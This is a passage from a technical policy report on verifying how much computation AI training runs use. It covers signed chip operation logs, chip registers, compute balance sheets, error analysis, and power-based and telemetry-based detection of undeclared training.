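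Petrie and Aarne considered 30 megabytes insignificant beside the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. The log's size could matter more for mixture-of-experts models, whose chips may send many short messages. In a model with a width of 16,384, the 16-bit values for one token take up 33 kilobytes, so even the hypothetical cluster's log would be about 14 times as large as a one-token message. They suggested that intermediate devices could summarise groups of chips where necessary. The groups would have to stay separate, or the summaries would bring back the double-counting.

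Long transfers cause another difficulty, because if an accelerator keeps working while it sends data, operations performed after the log is sent could still influence the end of the transfer. The interlock therefore adds an allowance to the count in advance and stops the transfer if the accelerator exceeds that allowance. It also holds back incoming data until the transfer is complete. The allowance makes the count slightly too high, but the error does not build up, because the receiver keeps the highest value rather than adding the values together. An allowance of one second's work on all 16,000 chips would be less than a millionth of the hypothetical run's total.

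When the weights leave the cluster, they can carry a signed certificate that contains the log. At 16 bits per parameter, the hypothetical model's weights take up 800 gigabytes, and many accelerators would each export a share of them. Every share's log would list nearly all 16,000 sessions. If 1,000 accelerators exported shares, adding their totals would give about 4.8 × 10^28 operations. Merging the logs entry by entry, so that each session counts once, gives the correct total of 4.8 × 10^25.

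The certificate also links training jobs that are months apart. If the developer later loaded the weights onto 2,000 other chips and fine-tuned the model with 2 × 10^24 operations, the log would include both the old and new sessions, for a total of 5 × 10^25. The four runs of 9 × 10^24 operations would also be added together, for a total of 3.6 × 10^25. If another company did the fine-tuning, the certificate would give it the original total it needs for the EU's one-third rule, before adjustments for work such as recomputation.

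Developers may not want to publish a log that reveals the size of their cluster. Petrie and colleagues suggested that the guarantee processors could reduce the log to a statement such as "fewer than 10^25 operations". Such a statement is enough to check a threshold, but nobody could safely combine several of them later, because they do not show which sessions the models have in common.

### Earlier computation hidden in outside data

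Training text, users' messages and results from ordinary computers reach the accelerators without being logged, and any of them could contain the product of earlier computation. For example, a developer could save a half-trained model's weights without the certificate, label the file as training data and load it into a new session, whose count would start from zero. Petrie and colleagues called this an open problem but thought it could probably be solved.

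Petrie and Aarne's first answer is an audit. The interlock calculates a hash of all data that arrives from outside and logs the hash and the amount of data. Later, an auditor examines the data, perhaps by checking a random sample and the data's source, and signs a statement that data with this hash came from people. If the data changed between the training and the audit, the hashes would no longer match.

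A sample should be enough to find hidden weights. At four bytes per token, the hypothetical run's 15 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes, so 800 gigabytes of weights would make up about 1.3% of the files. An auditor who examined 300 random pieces of equal size would have a 98% chance of picking at least one that contained weights. Text written by another AI model would be much harder to recognise, and it is the outside data most likely to have taken a lot of undeclared computation to produce.

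Their other answer is to delay when data can be used. The auditor would confirm having seen the data's hash a certain time earlier, without needing to inspect the data. A public blockchain that recorded the hash could serve the same purpose. Petrie and Aarne gave the example of accelerators that stop after 10^26 operations and accept unexplained data only after three months. A developer that wanted to reach 10^27 would have to restart ten times, which they said would take at least 30 months. Ten stretches of training need only nine waits, however, so the minimum is 27 months plus the training time.

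The delays slow down the developers with the most chips by the largest factor. The hypothetical cluster, which needs about four and a half months for 10^26 operations, would take 45 months to reach 10^27 without the delays and 72 with them. A cluster ten times as large would reach 10^27 in four and a half months without the delays but would need more than 31 with them.

A delay works for a cap but works poorly for a reporting threshold. A developer could split a run of 1.8 × 10^25 operations in half, wait three months and load the weights as old data. Each certificate would show 9 × 10^24 operations, below the EU threshold. The second log would still list a large unexplained file. The regulator could ask about the file, but would then need the audit after all.

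Developers could also run two supposedly separate clusters at once and pass results between them as outside data. Petrie and Aarne thought even a few seconds' delay might slow the training significantly. In the hypothetical run, each step takes 5.6 seconds, so a five-second delay at every step would nearly double the training time. But some newer training methods exchange results much less often. If the clusters exchanged results only every 500 steps, or about every 47 minutes, the delay would add less than 0.2% to the training time. Ansari noted that startups had already used such methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

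Reinforcement learning may bring in outside data constantly, for example when a model runs a program on an ordinary computer and reads the result. A delay of months is impossible here, and the hashes could outgrow the log. In Reflection's Beam run, the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. If each attempt brought in one outside result, the 32-byte hashes would total more than 3.2 gigabytes, about a hundred times the 30 megabytes in the estimate. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, could combine them into a single hash, but somebody would still have to audit the results.

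### Overcounting and missing work

The scheme counts all the work that could have influenced the weights, whether or not it did. This makes it hard to hide a contribution, but the total can be much higher than the count the law requires. If the hypothetical cluster had done other work at the same rate for ten days and the operator had not restarted the chips, the log would include another 7.4 × 10^24 operations. A single message from a busy inference server could add that server's whole history to the total. Developers would have to keep training separate from other work and restart their chips between jobs, which some already do for other reasons.

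The difference could be very large for distillation. If the teacher's answers came with a certificate, the student's log would include the operations used to train the teacher and generate the answers. A student trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would then appear to have used at least 4.1 × 10^25. The regulator could subtract the teacher's training because the log lists each session separately, but it would need the teacher's certificate to identify those sessions. The detailed log is therefore more useful than a single total when the law excludes some kinds of work. However, it can't separate excluded from included work within a session, so recomputation stays in the count.

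The scheme can also miss work. Petrie and Aarne noted that an accelerator shares its count with the others only when it sends them data, so failed attempts at generating training examples may go unrecorded. This matters in the EU, where the Commission counts discarded samples of private synthetic data toward training compute. If 100 chips each generate and check one sample, and only the ten with good samples send them on, the logs omit 90% of the work.

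The gap is narrower than this example suggests, because work goes uncounted only if a chip restarts or the job ends before the chip has sent anything. If one chip generated all 100 samples, its count would include the failures as soon as it sent a success. The failures would also be counted if the chips sent every sample to a central judge, because the judge's decision would then carry all their logs. A developer could exploit the gap by restarting chips after every failure, though the restarts would take time.

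Whether the count includes discarded training steps similarly depends on what restarts. When a run fails, the developer usually returns to weights saved earlier and loses the steps since then. If the chips restart, the new sessions begin with the log that came with the saved weights, so the lost steps drop out of the count. If only the software restarts, the sessions continue and the lost steps stay in the count. Restarts also lengthen the log. If the hypothetical cluster restarted every chip 103 times, as often as Beam's initial training had to recover, the log would grow to about 1.7 million entries, or 47 megabytes.

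The most serious weakness is that one compromised interlock could remove the history of an entire run. It could accept the finished weights with their complete log and export them with a new log that listed only its own work. O'Gara and colleagues described a similar risk for limits on cluster size, where a few compromised devices could connect clusters that are meant to be separate. With readings from every chip, an operator hiding a sixth of the run had to alter about 2,700 chips. Here the operator needs to alter only one, and an inspector who examined 20 of the 16,000 at random would have only a 0.1% chance of finding it. Each chip's permanent total would still include the work, so the regulator should collect those totals as well as the certificates.

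### From specification to prototype

As of December 2026, no working prototype of this counting scheme appears to exist. Ansari gave verifiable claims from guarantee processors the same readiness grade as on-chip metering.

The algorithms may be easier to develop than the rest of the system. Petrie and Aarne estimated that basic checks, including a check on the number of operations that contributed to an output, would take about four person-years to develop. The checks also need the trusted processor and the secure enclosure, and Petrie and Aarne estimated that developing the whole system would cost $10 million to $100 million. The system would have to work with the networks that developers already use. For instance, some network switches add up results from many accelerators as the data passes through, so each of those switches would need its own trusted processor to keep the log intact.

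A related system, built for *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), checks the computation itself instead of counting operations. In this system, a company that fine-tunes models for customers divides the computation into blocks and records hashes of the numbers at the block boundaries. A customer can later choose some blocks, recompute them in a trusted execution environment and compare the results. The comparison allows small differences because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

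This kind of check could complement a meter by helping a regulator confirm how many tokens the developer trained on. An operation count alone cannot show this when the developer claims to have used recomputation. The check does not reveal training that the developer left out of its records, but a meter would at least show that the chips had done more work than the records explain.

Keeping these records currently slows training and takes a lot of storage. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a survey, reports that a system of this kind slowed training by 11–36% and stored 179–304 gigabytes for every 2,048 samples with a 14-billion-parameter model. At that rate, the hypothetical run's 1.8 billion passages of 8,192 tokens would require 160 to 270 petabytes, before allowing for its much larger model. The survey also mentions a proposal to record hash trees in real time during frontier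 training, but so far this is only a research agenda.

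## Adding up the chips and finding what is missing

The sum of the signed readings is a lower bound on the operations a developer's chips executed, because including an omitted chip could only raise it. In the hypothetical run, each of the 16,000 chips records about 3 × 10^21 operations. If the developer submits readings from only 3,000 of them, the regulator gets a total of 9 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold, although all 16,000 together executed 4.8 × 10^25.

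A regulator can therefore use an incomplete sum to prove that a run crossed a threshold. To prove that a run stayed below the threshold, the regulator has to know which chips exist and who has them.

### Registering the chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering every high-performance AI chip when it is made. A central database would hold each chip's serial number, owners, declared use and transfers. The factory is a convenient place to start, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. They thought a register of owners and locations could be ready in less than a year.

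Chips already in use are harder to trace. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of the millions that exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests checking owners' reports against manufacturers' and distributors' sales records from the previous few years. But Avellar and Grunewald point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that many Nvidia chips pass through a few large distributors to a scattered network of small resellers. And US export records show what companies have shipped over the years, not what is in a building today.

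The regulator could check the register by comparing the number of chips shipped with the number owners can account for. Suppose manufacturers have shipped a million chips. Owners report 960,000 in service and 20,000 in warehouses, and can prove that they scrapped another 12,000. That leaves 8,000 chips, or 0.8% of the total, unaccounted for. At the hypothetical chip's average of 4 × 10^14 operations per second, each could perform 1.26 × 10^22 operations a year, so together the missing chips could reach California's threshold of 10^26 in a year.

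*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making the last recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip, which would give every seller a reason to check the buyer. It also argues that random audits would probably be enough, because a frontier training run needs a lot of chips. The arithmetic supports this. If inspectors choose 375 chips at random from a million and find them all, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.8% are missing. For the EU threshold, they would need to rule out a gap of 0.08%, which takes a sample of about 3,750 chips. They would have to sample from the manufacturers' shipping lists, because owners' declarations would not include undeclared chips.

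A serial number is not always enough to identify a chip. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme included showing inspectors non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers. They suggest checking serial numbers first, then having a powered-on chip prove its identity with its cryptographic key. A chip with a secure meter could do this by signing a nonce in front of the inspector.

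Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. They expect little disruption, because a study of 1,056 data-centre GPUs found that the operator already replaced about 0.45% of them a year, which would be 4,500 chips in a fleet of a million. Recalling 375 more would add 8% to that number, but recalling 3,750 would add over 80%. For the stricter audit, it seems more practical to collect signed answers from chips in their racks and recall only a few as a check.

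### Silent, failed and sold chips

The register lists the chips that should report, and numbering their reports would help the regulator spot missing ones. Each chip could sign a daily report containing its running total of operations and a number that rises by one with each report. If the regulator receives reports 41 and 43, it knows that 42 is missing, but the total in report 43 still includes the missing day's work. If nothing arrives after report 41, the chip could be switched off, broken or still in use.

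A strict regulator could assume that any chip not reporting is running at peak speed, which for the hypothetical chip is 8.6 × 10^19 operations a day. When the chip next reports, its real total would replace the assumed one. This rule wouldn't penalise an operator that had switched the chip off, because the chip's total would be unchanged, apart from any rounding at restart, proving that it was idle.

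A broken chip may never send a final report. In a fleet of a million chips, operators replace 4,500 each year. If those chips were still working, they could perform 5.7 × 10^25 operations a year. That is well above the EU threshold, so the owner's word that they had failed would not be enough. The owner could return each chip to its manufacturer or destroy it in front of an inspector. Baker and colleagues proposed checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction.

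Sales are easier to handle. At the handover, the chip signs a reading that closes the seller's account and opens the buyer's. If the buyer never registers the chip, the seller remains the last recorded holder.

### Which chips belong to a cluster

The connections between chips can also reveal missing ones. O'Gara and colleagues suggested encrypting these connections so that a developer could prove which chips formed a cluster. Two chips could check each other's certificates before exchanging data, and each could later sign a list of the chips it had connected to. If 71 chips in a rack of 72 sent reports and all listed the missing one, the regulator would know which chip's reading to ask for.

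These lists would not reveal a separate cluster in which no chip reports, so the regulator would still need the register. O'Gara and colleagues also noted that developers use many different chips and network layouts. Chips from different manufacturers would need a common way to identify one another.

### Balancing the compute budget

Once the regulator has readings from every chip, it can compare the total with the work the owner declares. This is compute accounting, and it works like a household budget:

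Unexplained remainder = capacity − verified idle time − declared uses

The table shows a year's balance for an imaginary company with 100,000 of the hypothetical chips. For simplicity, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second whenever it is working.

| Item | Operations |
|---|---|
| Capacity over the year | 12.6 × 10^26 |
| Verified idle time | −1.9 × 10^26 |
| Declared training | −4.0 × 10^26 |
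| Serving customers | −5.5 × 10^26 |
| Declared research | −1.0 × 10^26 |
| Unexplained remainder | 0.2 × 10^26 |

The remainder is 2 × 10^25 operations, which is only 1.6% of the company's capacity but twice the EU threshold. Secure meters would replace the first two lines with a signed total of 10.7 × 10^26, so the regulator would not have to estimate capacity or idle time.

The balance lets a company prove that it did not do something, such as train a model above a threshold. In the example given by Petrie and colleagues, a developer would provide verified records of all its workloads, show that none contributed to training such a model, and show that together they used the full capacity of its data centres.

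Finding what is missing becomes harder as the number of chips grows. A million chips at 4 × 10^14 operations per second deliver about 1.3 × 10^28 operations a year. One per cent of that is 1.3 × 10^26, enough for a run above California's threshold.

| Chips in the balance | Operations per year | Share equal to the EU threshold | Share equal to California's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 5% | 50% |
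| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 1 million | 1.3 × 10^28 | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 10 million | 1.3 × 10^29 | 0.008% | 0.08% |

Checking the balance every month would not make the task easier. For a million chips, a 1% remainder in one month would be only about 10^25 operations, but a training run can last many months, and twelve such remainders add up to 1.3 × 10^26. The regulator would have to keep a running total of the remainders.

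It also matters where the remainder occurs. With a million chips, a remainder of one per cent could mean that 10,000 chips in one building worked all year on something undeclared, or that every chip had 14 unexplained minutes a day. The first would be far more useful for training a model, and readings from individual chips would show which had happened.

An operator could also combine a small unexplained remainder with a small number of unregistered chips. Baker and colleagues therefore suggested a buffer, such as halving the limit for each. With a million chips and California's threshold, the regulator could then accept an unexplained remainder of 0.4% and 0.4% of chips missing from the register.

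### How much work a declaration explains

To draw up the balance, the regulator must decide how much chip time or how many operations a declared job should have used. Baker and colleagues described several ways to do this for data centres with outside sensors, and two of them would also work with signed readings.

One method is to count chip-hours and assume that the operator ran its declared jobs efficiently. The hypothetical run needed 25 million chip-hours at a model FLOP utilisation (MFU) of 40%. If the regulator assumes that 50% was achievable, the declared 3.6 × 10^25 operations account for only 20 million chip-hours. The other 5 million look suspicious, even though the developer was honest. But if the regulator assumes 40% and the developer achieves 50%, the developer has 5 million chip-hours left over, enough for another 9 × 10^24 undeclared operations.

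Baker and colleagues preferred to assume high efficiency and offer technical help to operators that fell short of it. This could cause many false alarms. If a regulator assumed an MFU of 50% for Beam's initial training, which ran at 21%, the regulator could not account for more than half of the run's chip-hours.

The other method compares operations directly, so the regulator doesn't need to assume a level of efficiency, but it does have to allow for recomputation. With full recomputation, the chips in the hypothetical run record 4.8 × 10^25 operations for a declared 3.6 × 10^25. If the regulator allows a third extra, the two totals match exactly. A developer that received the same allowance but trained without recomputation could perform another 1.2 × 10^25 operations without exceeding it, which is more than the EU threshold.

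The rules could limit how far hardware FLOP can exceed model FLOP. Baker and colleagues noted that banning any excess would make training considerably less efficient. The two counts normally match when a company only runs finished models, so the limit would mainly affect training.

An unexplained remainder would not prove a violation. Baker and colleagues suggested that the verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate the site or activity more closely. In extreme cases, it could demand that some clusters pause while it investigates.

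### How errors add up

Adding up many readings removes some errors almost completely and leaves others at full size. If each chip's reading has an independent error of typical size σ, some readings are too high and others too low, and the typical error of the total is

σ ÷ √n

for n chips that do equal amounts of work. With 16,000 chips and errors of 5%, this gives 5% ÷ 126, or about 0.04%. The hypothetical run's total of 4.8 × 10^25 would be wrong by only about 2 × 10^22 operations. If all the chips read 5% too high, however, the total would also be 5% too high, by 2.4 × 10^24 operations.

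Some errors fall between these extremes. If the 16,000 chips came in ten equal batches, and each batch had its own 5% error, the typical error of the total would be 5% ÷ √10, or 1.6%.

A permanent digital counter records every event, so it should have very little independent error. Sampling can add some, and so can reading the chips at slightly different times, but a one-minute delay in a 65-day run changes a chip's reading by only about 0.001%. Most of the serious errors described earlier are shared across chips. A wrong tile size affects every chip that uses the same conversion, a counter that misses one type of matrix unit misses it on every chip of that design, and padding and filler operations affect every chip that runs the same software.

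Errors that chips share because of their design are easy to find. A laboratory can run known matrix multiplications on a few chips, measure the error and correct the readings from all the others, including past readings. It can't correct for padding and filler this way, because they depend on the developer's software.

If a total could be wrong by up to 5% in either direction, the regulator can be sure that a run was below the EU threshold only if the reading is under 9.5 × 10^24, and above it only if the reading is over 1.05 × 10^25. Full recomputation, which the Commission does not require developers to count, raises the upper figure to 1.4 × 10^25. If up to 10% of the developer's work might also be on unreported chips, the lower figure falls to about 8.6 × 10^24. A developer with a reading between 8.6 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 would then need to supply more evidence.

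The Commission allows a 30% margin for a single model's estimate. A company-wide balance requires much greater accuracy than that, because the remainder is a small difference between two large numbers. In the imaginary company's balance, a 5% error in the signed total would be 5.4 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the remainder.

Measuring each declared job with the same meters would partly solve this problem. The meters would overstate the total and the declared uses by the same percentage, so the remainder would also be only 5% too high. The regulator could then identify work that the company had not assigned to any job. It would still have to check that each job was what the company claimed, perhaps by comparing its measurement with the nominal count, and the shared error would not cancel in that comparison.

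### Old chips, other makers and other sites

For years after manufacturers introduce meters, many data centres will also contain chips without them. The regulator could use chip-hours to calculate an upper limit on the operations those chips performed. Suppose 4,000 older chips, each with a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, work alongside newer ones for 65 days. The older chips could perform at most 6.7 × 10^24 operations. If the metered chips recorded 3.6 × 10^25, the run is above the EU threshold regardless of how much the older chips were used. If they recorded 5 × 10^24, the total could be anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so whether the run is above the threshold depends on how much the older chips were used.

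Avellar and Grunewald suggest assuming a default utilisation when nobody can measure the real one. With a default of 40%, the older chips would add 2.7 × 10^24 operations, and the total would fall below the threshold. The assumption is reasonable for an estimate, but it is weak evidence for clearing a developer.

Manufacturers may also define an operation in different ways. One maker's counter could record a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation instead of two. If half of the hypothetical chips did so, the total would be 3.6 × 10^25 instead of 4.8 × 10^25. This happens to be the correct number of model FLOP, so the mistake could easily go unnoticed. Each signed reading should therefore identify the chip model and the version of its counter, and regulators could publish conversion factors based on the same laboratory tests of every manufacturer's chips.

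Renting from several cloud providers creates another gap. If a developer uses 4 × 10^24 operations at each of three providers, the total of 1.2 × 10^25 exceeds the EU threshold, but no single provider's count does. Ansari noted that providers' records are not combined and don't cover chips that companies keep on their own premises.

Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, each compute provider would calculate the operations it supplied to every large customer, check the sum against the hours it billed, and report twice a year. Providers would also share information with each other, as banks do to detect fraud. Reporting twice a year may be too infrequent for a training threshold, because the hypothetical cluster performs 10^25 model FLOP in 18 days and the EU gives a model's provider only two weeks to notify the Commission.

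The register is also harder to maintain across national borders. Avellar and Grunewald wanted a US register to include chips resold between foreign countries, but expected that some governments might not cooperate. The Chip Security Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. This would help keep the register up to date, but only once a chip is installed and connected to a network.

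A single training run can also use several distant sites connected by slow links. According to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the EU threshold, to train a model with 72.7 billion parameters. Distributing a run above the threshold would be harder, but a register that covers only very large data centres could miss part of such a run. Scher and Thiergart recommended tracking chips instead of buildings partly for this reason.

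It is still difficult to decide the minimum size for registration. Registering every small owner would burden universities and small companies, and Baker and colleagues thought small users could perhaps be exempt. But 1,000 of the hypothetical chips can perform 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a year. According to Rahman, the proposed international agreement would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen of the hypothetical chips could perform about 2 × 10^23 operations a year, so the operator of a large undeclared run would need many clusters of that size, which would make the run harder to hide.

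### What the readings reveal about a business

Daily readings from every chip would reveal a lot about a company. If the totals on 16,000 chips rose together for 65 days and then stopped, a competitor that saw them could guess that the company had finished training a model. Smaller daily rises and falls in activity would show how many customers were using its products. Dividing each chip's operations by its hours would show how efficient the company's software was, and chips that stopped reporting would show how often its hardware failed.

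Baker and colleagues considered information about who owns chips less sensitive than information about how they are used, because usage information can include a company's models and training methods. Operation counts are closer in sensitivity to ownership records, but O'Gara and colleagues warned that companies could still worry about trade secrets and that governments could misuse reporting for surveillance.

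The simplest way to hide the daily pattern of customer demand is to report less often. With monthly totals, however, the regulator can take up to a month to notice that a chip has stopped reporting. The chips could instead send a daily signal that confirms only that they are still reporting, and reveal their totals once a quarter.

A trusted computer could also add up the readings. It would check every signature and give the regulator only the total, the number of chips included and a hash of their identity numbers. Suppose the register lists 16,000 chips and the sum includes 15,940. At peak speed, the missing 60 could have performed at most 3.4 × 10^23 operations in 65 days, or 0.7% of the hypothetical run's total. The regulator could decide whether that gap matters without seeing the readings of individual chips.

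Chips can produce a total without revealing their readings to any computer. Each pair of chips agrees on a secret random number. One chip adds the number to its reading, and the other subtracts it from its own. The table shows three chips with readings in units of 10^20 operations. Chips A and B share the number 4, A and C share 10, and B and C share 3.

| Chip | True reading | Calculation | Reported number |
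|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 + 4 + 10 | 19 |
| B | 7 | 7 − 4 + 3 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 9 − 10 − 3 | −4 |
| Total | 21 | | 21 |

The random numbers cancel in the sum, so the total is correct even though every reported number is wrong. In practice the random numbers would be far larger than the readings, so that no one could infer the true readings from the reported numbers. The meters would have to add the random numbers before signing, because otherwise the operator could change the readings at this step.

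If one chip fails to report, the random numbers it shared with the others no longer cancel and the total becomes meaningless. This makes an omission obvious, but in a cluster of 16,000 chips some will fail in most months. The remaining chips would need a safe way to remove the numbers they shared with a failed chip.

Aggregated readings also don't show where an unexplained remainder occurred. A regulator that sees only a company's total cannot tell whether 10,000 chips worked on something undeclared or a million chips each had a few unrecorded idle minutes. The company could keep the individual readings and give the regulator a hash of them with each report. If too much was later left unexplained, the regulator could ask for the readings from one site and use the hash to check that the company had not changed them.

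## Checking the total with power readings and other outside evidence

A regulator could compare a signed count with measurements from outside the chip, such as its electricity use, or try to rely on those measurements alone. Outside measurements suit chips that are already in use, because a technician can clamp a sensor around a power cable without changing the chip. However, electricity use is only an indirect measure of the number of operations, and researchers have tested most of these methods on one or two chips or in simulations.

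### Estimating operations from power

Every operation takes energy, so a regulator can estimate the number of operations from the energy the chips used:

C ≈ (E − E₀) ÷ r

Here E is the total energy, E₀ is the energy used for everything except arithmetic, and r is the energy per operation. If arithmetic in the hypothetical run takes 640 watts per chip, it uses 5.8 × 10^13 joules across all chips over 65 days. At 1.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, that is 4.8 × 10^25 operations.

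In 2026, a researcher tried this kind of estimate on two Nvidia V100s, which trained small language models in 88 configurations. The correct counts came from the shapes of the tensors, as in FlopCounterMode. The formula's median error was 15.1% with three signals (power, memory activity and traffic between the two chips) and 12.9% with power alone. A small neural network that used all three signals reduced the error to 10.4%.

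For a typical honest run, these errors are well within the European Commission's 30% margin. But when the researcher designed workloads to mislead the estimate, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. An error that large would make a run of 1.6 × 10^25 operations look like one of 9.4 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. The neural network was the most accurate method on ordinary workloads but the easiest to mislead.

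The experiment used far fewer and much older chips than a frontier training run, which uses thousands. The power readings came from sensors on the chips' own boards, and an operator might be able to falsify those readings. The same person designed both the estimates and the attempts to distort them. The correct counts were in model FLOP, which exclude recomputed operations, but energy use depends on all the operations the chips execute, so full recomputation could make an estimate too high.

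### How much work a power reading can miss

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how many undeclared operations a developer could run without using a suspicious amount of energy. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, the chip's voltage and how far the data has to travel. The developer controls all of these, and a power meter cannot measure any of them separately.

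By their formula, the energy total leaves room for at most

H = ((r₁ − r₀) × C + ΔE₀) ÷ r₂

hidden operations. C is the declared number of operations, r₀ and r₁ are the lowest and highest plausible energy for each of them, ΔE₀ is the uncertainty in the energy used for other purposes, and r₂ is the lowest energy for a hidden operation.

Suppose the regulator knows only that each of the 4.8 × 10^25 declared operations used between 1.2 and 1.5 picojoules. If the developer runs them at 1.2 picojoules, it can use the remaining 0.3 picojoules per operation for hidden 8-bit operations, which take 0.6 picojoules each. Even with no uncertainty about other energy use, the developer could perform 2.4 × 10^25 hidden operations, more than twice the EU threshold.

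The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The hypothetical run's declared operations use at least 53% of the chips' capacity. If 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast, the remaining 47% has room for 8.4 × 10^25 operations, so energy is the tighter limit in this example.

Using measurements on Nvidia A100s, Kimpson and colleagues found that in the worst case a power reading could miss 1.16 times as many operations as the chips could perform in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. This limit is cautious because it assumes that everything the regulator cannot see favours the cheater at once, which perhaps no real schedule could achieve. But a schedule designed to match the expected energy use still hid at least 0.41 of the chips' capacity. For the hypothetical cluster, which can perform 9 × 10^25 operations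 in 65 days, that fraction would be 3.7 × 10^25 operations.

The limit fell to 0.059 under the strictest conditions, in which the regulator could also re-run the declared work at the operating conditions it had observed. For the hypothetical cluster, this is 5.3 × 10^24 operations, about half the EU threshold. That would be accurate enough to be useful, but meeting those conditions requires much more access than a power meter provides.

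Power readings seem better suited to checking a signed count than to replacing it. If an operator altered 2,700 chips so that they signed counts that had not risen, a sensor on each chip would show them drawing as much power as the others. A firmware flaw that made all 16,000 chips undercount by a sixth would be harder to notice, because the apparent energy per operation would rise from 1.2 to 1.44 picojoules, still within the plausible range in the example above.

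### Telling training from other work

Compute thresholds apply to training, so the regulator also needs to know whether the chips were training a model. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to identify training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. A program that learned from these examples classified 98.2% of the recordings correctly when no one had manipulated the readings.

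The method misclassified other work as training in 3.06% of cases. If those errors were evenly spread, a chip that served customers all day and was checked separately every 30 seconds would produce about 88 false alarms a day. A regulator would therefore need to look for repeated alarms before investigating.

The researchers then used 20 kinds of disguise to hide training over five rounds, improving the classifier after each round. In the last round, the evader knew how the classifier worked. The improved classifier detected 43–87% of training hidden by disguises from that round that it had no examples of. Once it was given examples of a disguise to learn from, it detected that disguise every time. It also detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several chips at once. This is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips, but the tests used no more than eight.

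These results depend on accurate readings, which the owner of a data centre could falsify. Rahman and Tajdari concluded that the chip would need a protected way to read the values, a hardware key to sign them, and secure boot for the monitoring software. A secure operation counter needs largely the same parts, so a chip that had them could also sign its operation count.

A sensor outside the chip avoids this problem. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million samples per second, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. Training was easiest to recognise when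 the chip updated the model's parameters, because this step is limited by memory speed and causes a brief dip in power.

They made another 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises, even without examples of the disguise it was tested on. The fourth disguise mixed inference with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adjusts only a small set of parameters. The classifier detected 48–88% of this training, depending on the model, and adding a rule to detect the dip raised this to at least 98%. A similar disguise was also the hardest for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to detect. This kind of disguise seems better suited to modifying an existing model than to training a large one from scratch.

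The disguises slowed training by 28–69%. At those speeds, the hypothetical run would take 90 to 212 days instead of 65. However, Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, and the regulator would need physical access to every chip it wanted to measure this way.

One meter for a whole building would be much easier to install. The building's power use rises and falls with each training step. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this pattern and designed a program to follow it even when the pattern's speed drifts. Given at least two meter readings per second, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

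They tested eight ways of hiding the pattern, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the program. The strongest version hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the program still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, models trained with these irregular steps also needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same loss. With that increase, the hypothetical model would need between 6.9 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 model FLOP instead of 3.6 × 10^25. A developer that hid the pattern from the power meter this way would therefore raise the total on a signed operation counter.

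The method has not been tried on a real data centre. The simulated training runs had a cycle of about 0.7 to 2 seconds, whereas each step of the hypothetical run takes 5.6 seconds, so the program would need adjusting. Filler operations and the power supplies described earlier, which smooth out changes in power use, could also weaken the pattern. An honest operator might use them to protect the electricity grid and unintentionally make its training harder to detect.

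### Testing a chip by timing its answers

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* examines the case in which the regulator trusts neither the chip nor the computer that controls it. The regulator sends the chip a task and measures how long the answer takes, because the answer arrives late if the chip is busy with something else.

The paper describes four kinds of task and reports tests of them on Nvidia's T4 and H100. One is a search for a number whose hash meets a condition, which the chip can spread over thousands of threads. Another is a calculation that must run one step at a time, and a third uses large matrix multiplications to test the matrix units. These three all slowed down when a language model was running on the same chip.

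The fourth task tests the chip's memory. The regulator fills part of it with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a hash that depends on that data. On an H100 with 60 gigabytes of random data, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory instead of the chip's own. When a model with 72 billion parameters ran on the same chip, some of the data no longer fit in the chip's memory, and the delay revealed this.

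The first three tests use computing time and power while they run. The memory test uses very little of either, but it occupies most of an H100's memory, so it would be impractical on a chip training a large model. It might be more useful for confirming that chips a developer declares idle are idle, which the regulator needs to know for the compute balance. The paper gives no rates of false alarms or missed detections, and none of the tests counts the operations a chip has performed for other work.

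### Accounting for compute with outside sensors

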